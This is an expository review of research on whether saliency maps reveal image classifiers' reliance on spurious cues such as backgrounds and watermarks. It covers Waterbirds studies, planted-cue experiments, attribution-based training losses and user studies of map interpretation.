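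Marani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the maps of a biased network tend to highlight spurious features. That may well be true, but the maps can differ between the groups even when the network relies on the background equally in both. Suppose that water adds 2 to the "waterbird" logit, while a waterbird adds 1 and a landbird subtracts 1. For a waterbird on a lake, the "waterbird" map puts two thirds of its colour on the water and one third on the bird. For a landbird on a lake, ReLU sets the bird's negative contribution to zero, so all the colour falls on the water, even though the water still adds 2 to the logit.

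### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What varied | Map | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Training method | DeepLiftShap, every pixel | Accuracy on swapped backgrounds | Almost no relation on Waterbirds |
| Serianni and colleagues | Bias in the training data | Grad-CAM, all values | Worst-group accuracy | Both fell as bias rose |
| Moayeri and colleagues | Type of network | Grad-CAM above 0.5 | Sensitivity to noise | Similar maps, different sensitivity |
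| Marani and colleagues | Group of photographs | Grad-CAM above 0.7 | Whether the photograph breaks the pattern | More overlap with the spurious region when it does |

The size of the differences in background reliance probably explains much of why the two studies' results differ. Serianni and colleagues compared networks whose worst-group accuracy ranged from 21% to 81%, and averaged over many networks and thousands of images. A rough measure can detect a difference that large. Most of the networks in Chang and colleagues' study were trained on the same biased data with different methods, and the training method affects how well a network recognises birds as well as how much it uses the background.

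The results also depend on the type of map. Chang and colleagues used the size of each pixel's value and ignored its sign, so background that counted against the answer looked the same as background that supported it. Standard Grad-CAM drops the negative values. An averaging error can make Grad-CAM highlight regions the network cannot use, but this error does not occur on the last layer of a ResNet, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreement here.

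The map's resolution can change the result even when the training method stays the same. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on Waterbirds-100, where the background always matches the bird. The background's share of the map was 46% on a 7-by-7 grid and 59% when they altered the network to produce a 14-by-14 grid. Accuracy on swapped backgrounds was similarly low, at 42% and 38% respectively.

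### Training a network to move its map

If saliency maps track reliance on the background, training a network to keep its map off the background should reduce that reliance. Chang and colleagues' strong saliency penalty moved the map, but accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds fell. This may be because the penalty applies to gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the image. Dimming a lake slightly can leave a network's answer unchanged even if replacing the lake with a forest would change it.

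Setpal and Liu instead penalize the background's whole contribution. Their ContrastiveCAM subtracts the HiResCAM map for one class from the map for another, which removes any shift the classes share. If the network ends in a single linear layer, the cells of this difference map add up to the difference between the two logits, apart from any constant term.

Let $c_{ij}$ be the value in one cell of the map for the correct class minus the wrong one. With two classes, the ordinary loss and Setpal and Liu's context-regularised loss are

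$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{ordinary}}&=\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{bird}}c_{ij}-\sum_{\text{background}}c_{ij}\Big)\Big)\\
L_{\text{regularised}}&=\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{bird}}c_{ij}+\sum_{\text{background}}|c_{ij}|\Big)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the bird contributes 1 and the background contributes 2 towards the correct answer. If the network stopped using the background, the ordinary loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.31, while the regularised loss would fall from 1.31 to 0.31. Ordinary training therefore rewards the network for using a helpful background, whereas the regularised loss penalises any use of it. Training with the regularised loss requires an outline of the bird in each image, but the trained network can classify images without one.

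Setpal and Liu compared this loss with ordinary training and four other methods on the 7 by 7 grid. GALS steers the network's Grad-CAM maps using a vision-language model, and EBL penalises positive map values on the background. Context masking hides the background during training. Causal feature alignment uses the outlines to change the network's features. The table gives the results on Waterbirds-100.

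| Training | Background's share of map | Accuracy, usual pairings | Accuracy, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1% | 98.7% | 41.7% |
| EBL | 56.0% | 96.4% | 51.3% |
| GALS | 36.2% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Context masking | 22.5% | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| Causal feature alignment | 17.1% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| Context-regularised loss | 12.9% | 94.4% | 73.3% |

On the finer grid, the new loss raised accuracy on swapped pairings from 38.4% to 79.1% and cut the background's share of the map from 58.8% to 9.5%.

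Here the map tracks reliance fairly well. Across the six rows, the R² between the background's share of the map and accuracy on swapped pairings is about 0.79, ten times what Chang and colleagues found. Six averages are not many, but the difference has two plausible explanations. The training set contained no exceptions to the shortcut, so the networks varied widely in how much they used it, and the cells of this map add up to the quantity that determines the network's answer.

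EBL doesn't fit the pattern, because it increased the background's share of the map by 10 points while accuracy on swapped pairings rose by about 10 points. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs in generated scenes, EBL cut the background's share from 44.8% to 21.4%, but its accuracy in unfamiliar scenes was 81.2%, against 81.5% for ordinary training. GALS also moved the map on Spawrious, and it was less accurate than ordinary training.

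The new loss also minimises something close to the share of the map on the background, so a low share is weak evidence on its own. Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong cues in the surroundings, provides a better check. When Setpal and Liu covered the object with a grey shape, the model with ordinary training was still right 82.4% of the time. Models trained with the new loss were right 50.1% of the time on the coarse grid and 37.1% on the fine one. Noise tests like those on RIVAL10 showed the same change, with relative foreground sensitivity rising from −0.21 to +0.10 on the coarse grid at the lower noise level.

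So the new loss reduced reliance on the background, but it also lowered accuracy on Hard-ImageNet when the object was visible, from 95.8% to 91.4% on the coarse grid and to 88.5% on the fine one.

Even the best network in this study was 15 points less accurate on swapped pairings than on the usual ones, although less than a tenth of its map lay on the background. The network may still use the background through the cells over the bird, because those cells also respond to the bird's surroundings and the loss treats everything in them as bird. Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping, which does not constrain the maps, reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy without any photographs that broke the usual pairings, though their training details differed.

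Mitchell and colleagues use saliency maps in a training loss that doesn't require anyone to mark the bird. They train one network in the ordinary way and, alongside it, a second network with a penalty that pushes its saliency map towards the opposite of the first one's. The first network should learn the shortcut and the second should avoid it. With saliency maps computed over pixels and networks trained from scratch, this method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 23.5% with ordinary training to 50.7%, but lowered average accuracy from 82.2% to 62.8%.

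Mitchell and colleagues reached 89.0% accuracy in the worst group with a pretrained ResNet-50, using gradients at the network's late features instead of its pixels. But the method may not need a map. When the two networks had different designs, the researchers compared their internal activations instead. A vision transformer trained this way against a ResNet-50 still reached 91.9%, close to the 93.6% it reached when trained against another transformer. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the maps correctly located the shortcut.

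### Grouping photographs by their maps

ExMap uses saliency maps to replace missing background labels. Chakraborty and colleagues make a map of each validation image for an ordinarily trained network. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They then cluster the maps, treat each combination of cluster and bird label as a group, and retrain the last layer with these groups in place of the true ones.

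| Groups used to retrain the last layer | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.8% | 98.1% |
| Clusters of the network's features | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| True background labels | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| Clusters of saliency maps (ExMap) | 92.5% | 96.0% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 15.7 points, but clustering the network's features gave nearly all of that gain. The maps added 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. They helped more on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. With ordinary training, accuracy on UrbanCars images where both shortcuts were misleading was 69.0 points below average. Retraining with feature clusters reduced this gap to 63.4 points, and retraining with map clusters reduced it to 30.7.

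ExMap can succeed even if its saliency maps are not faithful, because clustering only requires the maps of birds on water to differ from those of birds on land. Maps that mark the wrong pixels can still differ in this way if they retain some of the texture of waves or bamboo.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the networks on birds with the background removed. Average accuracy dropped by 53.9 points for ordinary training, 29.9 for retraining with true labels and 17.5 for ExMap. They take this as evidence that ExMap relies least on the background. I would not put much weight on these drops. In their test, the network with ordinary training classified only 44.2% of the birds correctly, while Kirichenko and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% for a similar network on birds against plain grey. The result evidently depends heavily on how researchers remove the background, or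 on some other detail of the test.

ViG-Bias uses maps to describe the shortcut in words. Marani and colleagues keep only the highlighted parts of each photograph, caption them with a model, and collect words typical of the photographs the classifier got wrong. Adding such words to CLIP's text prompts gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 55.0% for words from the full photographs, so the maps evidently helped to pick out useful words. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works for shortcuts that occupy a particular place in the image.

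Researchers can also look for the shortcut inside the network and switch it off. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split a trained network's activations into about ten recurring patterns per class. For each misclassified photograph, they work out which change in the activations would correct the answer. They treat a pattern as suspect if these corrections tend to add it to missed waterbirds and remove it from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds.

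On Waterbirds, the image patches that most strongly activated the suspect patterns were on average more than 80% background. Suppressing these patterns without retraining the network raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points. Nothing else in the network changed, so the patterns must have been contributing to its mistakes.

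## Experiments with planted cues: can a map reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

In the Waterbirds studies, researchers mostly had to infer a network's reliance on the background from its accuracy. In planted-cue experiments, researchers instead add an artificial cue to one class of training images and confirm that the network depends on it before they look at the map.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple example. Every car image in the training set has a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner, and no cat image does, so the network learns that the square means "car". A plain gradient map rates each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the score. On test images with the square, this map hits the square 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM hits it 100% of the time.

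This is about the easiest version of the task, because the cue is small, bright and always in the same place, and the person reading the map already knows about it.

### The same images with two sets of labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appears in each kind of scene, with 1,000 images per pair. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then tested which parts of the image each network needed.

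| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. So each network needs its own part of the image and can do without the other. A good map should therefore be brighter on the dog for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim compared the two networks because even a blank map, which never highlights the wrong thing, can pass a test of one network alone. Of the saliency methods they tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference in brightness on the object.

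They also planted a shortcut for the scene network by putting a dog in every bamboo forest image. When no other scene had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every image of at least seven of the ten scenes, removing them changed accuracy by at most two points. As the network depended less on the dog, the dog's brightness in Grad-CAM maps fell by a roughly corresponding amount. Guided Backpropagation maps showed the dog's outline in every case.

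In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's output nearly unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave that region much higher values in over 80% of the images. Methods that multiply the map by the image are especially prone to this, because anything conspicuous in the photograph becomes conspicuous in the map.

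Grad-CAM does well in these tests, but all three concern false alarms. The bamboo forest experiment also has no exact right answer for how much of the map should fall on the dog. The network was still correct on 78% of the forests without the dog, so the bamboo alone was usually enough.

### Birds with random labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that introduced CAM, removed this ambiguity in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by making the birds useless for the task. They found the four pairs of species that a network trained on CUB confused most, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. For each experiment, they took one pair and replaced each image's species label with a positive or negative label chosen by coin toss. They then altered part of every positive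 image with a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue.

A network that ignores the alteration can expect to be right half the time. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained from scratch on such data, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on test images, so these 70 must have used the alteration. Nearly all of the map should then fall on the altered region $R$. Zhou and colleagues measured the share that did, where $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$:

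$$\text{share on the cue}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

In images without the alteration, $R$ is the place where it would have been, because a missing watermark is good evidence for the negative label.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, SHAP, and LIME (which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in score). None consistently placed close to 100% of the map on the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% a completely even map would have scored.

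The share of SHAP attribution that fell on watermarks rose steadily as the network became more accurate during training, and with the size of the watermark. For most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy. The maps also tended to reveal the network's reliance on a watermark more reliably when the watermark was present than when the network was responding to its absence. SHAP was therefore most useful for the cues a person would be most likely to notice without it.

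In a further experiment, the birds regained some of their value. Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so that a network using only the bird could be right at most a fraction $r$ of the time. How much credit should the alteration get now? One standard answer is the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy achievable with the alteration $M$, the original image features $O$, both, or neither. The alteration's credit is

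$$v_M=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[a(M,O)-a(O)\big]$$

For a perfect network, $a(M)$ and $a(M,O)$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, and $a(O)$ is at most $r$. The total credit is 0.5, so the alteration's share is at least $1.5-r$. If 70% of the labels are original ($r=0.7$), at least 80% of the credit should go to the alteration. With watermarks, the share of SHAP's attribution that went to the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as it should, and plain gradients stayed near the expected range for images that had the watermark. With the other alterations, the maps did not follow the pattern, including those from SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values.

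I think the share is a harsh measure, because faint noise over a large area adds up. Suppose a watermark fills 5% of the image at full brightness and the rest of the map has a value of 0.05. Only 51% of the map's total value is on the watermark, although nobody looking at the map would miss it. The scores show that the maps do not measure reliance accurately, but most users who are looking for something odd don't need that accuracy.

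### When the network combines several cues

In the experiments with coin-toss labels, one artefact determined the answer. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) used a framework called SMERF to make the network's reasoning more complex. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A simple rule is "yes if the large box is present". A more complex one is "yes if both boxes are present". The most complex rules are conditional, for example "if the small box is present, go by whether the large box is present; otherwise, go by the letter".

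They trained a small convolutional network on each of seven rules, then tested it on every combination of objects to confirm that it had learned the rule. A map passed if more than half of its total value fell on the objects that decided the answer.

For the two rules that depend on one object, most methods, including Grad-CAM, passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Every method did worse on the other five rules. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation was the only method to pass on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects for any of these five, and it did so only on the both-boxes rule. Adding irrelevant objects to the image also shifted part of the map onto them, even for simple rules.

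Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods in these tests, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. A user could not have worked out from its maps which rule the network followed.

The plain gradient's results depend on the test. In Yang and Kim's experiments, it did poorly in comparisons between networks but well in tests on a single network, such as checking whether a pasted object was dimmer in the map than the scenery it covered. SMERF measures how much of the whole map falls on the right object, so scattered noise lowers the score.

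A network trained on Waterbirds could plausibly learn a conditional rule too, such as using the lake only when the bird is small or partly hidden. A correct map of one photograph could then mislead a user about how the network classifies the next.

Black backgrounds make the task easier. When Kim and colleagues replaced them with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores generally fell, and on the hardest combinations of objects every method scored far below the pass mark, even with the simple rules. The researchers suggest treating the results on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on how well the methods would do in practice.

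### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which pixels to check. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation method could alert someone who doesn't know. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and nobody has told her.

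The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each dataset, they planted a cue, which was a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children before puberty.

To confirm that a network depended on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they called the network a spurious model (a shortcut network). If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class, they called it normal. This check is stricter than looking for a fall in accuracy, because it shows that the cue can override the rest of the image.

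They tested four kinds of map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They scored each map by its structural similarity to an ideal map that marks only the cue. As a rule of thumb, they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. A high score is a correct detection for a shortcut network and a false alarm for a normal network given the same images.

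| Cue and images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand X-rays | Shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, hand X-rays | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag, dogs | Shortcut | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag, dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur, hand X-rays | Shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
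| Blur, dogs | Shortcut | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The maps of the shortcut networks resemble the ideal map when the cue is a tag, and the results for stripes were similar, but the maps of the normal networks resemble it too. On the dog photographs the two sets of scores are almost the same, and the plain gradient scored higher for the networks that ignored the tag than for those that relied on it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would therefore learn very little about whether her network relied on it.

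Part of the similarity may come from how it is measured. An ideal map of a small tag is mostly dark, so any map that is dark outside the tag may resemble it. The gap between the two kinds of network is therefore more informative than either score. The gap was widest for Integrated Gradients on hand X-rays, at 0.21.

The blur is the cue most like a lake, since it affects the whole background, and the maps failed to reveal it even though the researchers knew what to look for. This may be partly because gradient maps often follow edges, which blurring removes. The size of the failure is less certain than the table suggests, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

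Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer who has only images without the cue by comparing the maps of shortcut and normal networks on such images. If the maps look alike, she can't use them to detect the shortcut. For the tag, the similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation, but only between 0.32 and 0.42 with the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown cue.

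I agree with the conclusion, but these numbers only weakly support it. By their own rule of thumb, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so the maps of the two kinds of network differed a good deal. The comparison also leaves out the similarity between two normal networks trained separately, which might be just as low. A better argument is that the engineer has only one network, and even if she had a normal one to compare it with, she could not tell from a difference between their maps of untagged X-rays that the problem was a tag.

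Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the shortcut networks looked like normal ones. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranked tagged training images highly when the test image had a tag, so the user would have had to start with a tagged image to find the shortcut.

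### Would people have rejected the network?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
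|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median rating of the shortcut network fell below the midpoint of the scale. With a warning, only the group that used TCAV rejected the network. Adebayo and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the methods are ineffective in practice.

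The maps did make people somewhat more doubtful of the shortcut network. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it a point lower than the normal network, whether or not they had a warning, while people with no explanation rated it at least as high as the normal one. But a median rating of 3 would not have prevented its use in a hospital.

### A patch that is missing

A shortcut can also cause an error when the cue is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such error, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. A user might conclude that the network had confused the animal's shape or colouring with a cow's, when the actual problem was the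 missing square.

Suppose, for example, that the animal adds 0.2 to both logits, the red square adds 3 to the sheep logit, and the cow logit has a constant of 1, which makes "cow" the default answer. For a sheep without the square, the logits are 0.2 for "sheep" and 1.2 for "cow", so the network chooses "cow" with 73% confidence. It does so because of the constant, which cannot appear on the map because it has no position in the image. The map can only highlight the animal, and rescaling shows its contribution of 0.2 at full brightness. A map of the cow logit minus the sheep logit would be blank, which would at least show that nothing in the picture favoured "cow".

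A network can respond to an empty corner, and a map can then mark it. In the textbook's experiment with cars and cats, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the empty corner in 92% of test images without the white square, against 56% for plain gradients. Bacha and George therefore overgeneralise when they say the failure is to be expected because methods that analyse only the test image cannot detect a missing patch. Still, a user who did not know about the white square would see only a highlighted patch of road or sky.

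Bacha and George's own method looks for the cause in the training data. For each training image, it computes how the network's weights would change to reduce the loss on that image, and compares this with the change that would reduce the loss on the misclassified test image. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

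A score near 1 means learning from the training image would also help with the test image, and a negative score means it would hurt. The method then makes a saliency map of the training image to show which pixels most affect $S$. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map shown for one of them highlights the square.

They tested this more systematically on small images of dogs, ships and cars by varying the share of dogs that had a patch in the corner. As the share grew, the network mistook more of the patched ships for dogs, and more of the brightest tenth of pixels in the training-image maps fell on the patch. The method started from test images that the researchers had patched themselves, but in the sheep example it started from an ordinary error. Being able to start from an ordinary error makes the method useful for discovery,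 since a user can find errors without knowing what caused them.

### Confirming a cue and discovering one

Most of the successes in these experiments confirm a cue that the researcher already suspected. The researcher picks images that contain the cue, makes the map for the class associated with it, and checks whether the map marks the cue. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this procedure for visible cues. Because they also found false alarms, I would add the same map from a network known not to use the cue.

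Saliency maps can confirm a suspected shortcut even when it has little effect on accuracy. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. A segmentation model outlined 12 named parts of each test image, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, and the researchers ranked the parts by their average value on the map. The watermark stood out once 15% of the training zebras had one. At 25%, the network's accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 points. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts and added one to every test image, so someone who did not suspect a watermark shortcut would not have got this result.

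To discover a cue, a user first has to see an image that contains it. If 20% of the images in a class have a watermark, the chance that ten random images include at least one with a watermark is 89%. If only 2% have one, the chance is 18%. The map then has to mark the watermark, and the user has to recognise it as a problem among everything else the maps highlight.

Maps do sometimes reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. The best-known case is a photographer's watermark on about 20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, which researchers noticed in maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation and then traced to the training data. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common inference from such cases that these methods can reveal shortcuts systematically. One success shows that discovery is possible, but it does not show how many shortcuts the same maps have missed.

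Researchers have tried to make discovery depend less on luck by analysing many maps together. One approach groups similar maps so that a person can inspect each group. Hinns and Martens point out that this tends to sort maps by position, so a watermark that appears in any of four corners may be split into four groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) likewise objects that pooling maps over a dataset assumes the shortcut is always in about the same place. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings across three models. This method doesn't require anyone to name the cue, but its fixed grid is also better suited to cues that stay in one place.

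### From a planted tag to a lake

A tag or a coloured square differs from a lake in that it has sharp edges, looks much the same in every image and covers a small area. The results for blur and stadium backgrounds suggest that maps do worse as conditions become more natural, but neither experiment used a natural background as the cue.

Hinns and Martens used photographs of people climbing, diving or fishing, where each activity has a typical setting in the training data. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the activities in other settings. As expected, the second network's maps gave more weight to the person in all three classes and generally less to the rock or water. However, the researchers did not report a separate measure of how much each network used the setting.

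The background shortcut in Waterbirds is easier to discover than a hidden tag. Most training pictures of waterbirds show water, so if the maps highlight it, anyone who looks at a few of them will notice. False alarms are the greater concern, and the evidence on them is incomplete. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which had few false alarms in Yang and Kim's experiments, and none of these studies tested Opti-CAM or any other confidence-optimised mask.

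Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on its maps, by training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method marks it. On Waterbirds, a researcher could assign the labels at random and then choose each background to match its label, so that only the background predicts the label. A good method should highlight almost nothing but the background. The researcher could also train a second network with backgrounds assigned at random, and swap the backgrounds of its test images to check that it hardly uses them. Maps of this network would show how often the same method highlights a lake that the network hardly uses.

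## What people conclude from saliency maps

Even a saliency map that faithfully highlights a lake helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion about the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

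The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong about two of them, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which mark the patches that most supported the answer, and answered the same questions again. Three judges read the replies and decided by majority vote whether each mentioned snow or the background.

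| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but nearly half the students had already thought of the snow, along with other possibilities. The experiment had no control group, so some of the change may come from seeing the photographs and answering a second time. The students also never saw a classifier that used the animal, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have made them distrust a sound classifier too.

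### Predicting the classifier's next answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky and wolf test with control groups, as part of experiments with 1,150 people recruited online. They measured understanding instead of trust. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, computed without the classifier.

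The classifier was wrong on half the photographs, so a participant who always named the animal shown would have predicted its answer half the time. In the third round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for those shown no maps and 61.4% for those shown the unrelated maps. The improvement therefore came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed about the classifier, not from having something extra to look at.

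Colin and colleagues then tried two harder tasks. In one, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. In the other, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. The table gives accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds.

| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
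|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, the benefit was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad. For leaves, it was significant for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped with foxes.

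Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions a network relies on but not what it detects there. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether pointed or wide ears favor a given class. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation, though with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could be responsible. A lake is easy to recognize at a glance, like the snow and unlike the relevant feature of a fox's ear, so background shortcuts are probably among the easier ones for people to understand from a map.

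A standard test of faithfulness removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much the class score falls. The methods that scored best on this test were no more useful to participants than the others, and perhaps slightly less useful. Either faithfulness is not enough to make a map useful, or the test is a poor measure of faithfulness.

### Deciding whether a classifier is fit for use

People can work out what a classifier relies on and still approve it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Unlike the husky study, this one included a normal classifier.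 The table gives median ratings.

| Classifier | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that ratings of the background classifier varied widely and that some participants would still have sold it. They conclude that people fail to identify defective classifiers from the maps and rely mainly on the predictions.

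That conclusion seems too harsh for the background shortcut. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating fell by two points, from probable approval to probable rejection, and most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Integrated Gradients did not change the median, although in a separate test its maps marked spurious backgrounds about as well as those of the other two methods. But all the participants saw both maps and predictions, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much effect the maps had on their own.

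Judging a classifier by its predictions can reveal that it was trained on wrong labels if its mistakes are visible, but it works badly for detecting a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. A network with 97% average accuracy on Waterbirds would make about one mistake in 33 photographs with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, so a tester who looked at a dozen would probably see no mistakes.

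### Maps that make wrong answers convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps help people notice when a classifier is wrong. They ran 19 studies of several explanation methods, with 50 online participants in each. In one study, participants saw bird photographs from the CUB dataset, each with a prediction and its Grad-CAM map but no species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

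If half the predictions are right, a prediction that a participant believes is then right only 52% of the time:

$$\frac{0.724}{0.724+0.672}\approx 0.52$$

On ImageNet photographs, participants believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones, which raises the figure to 56%.

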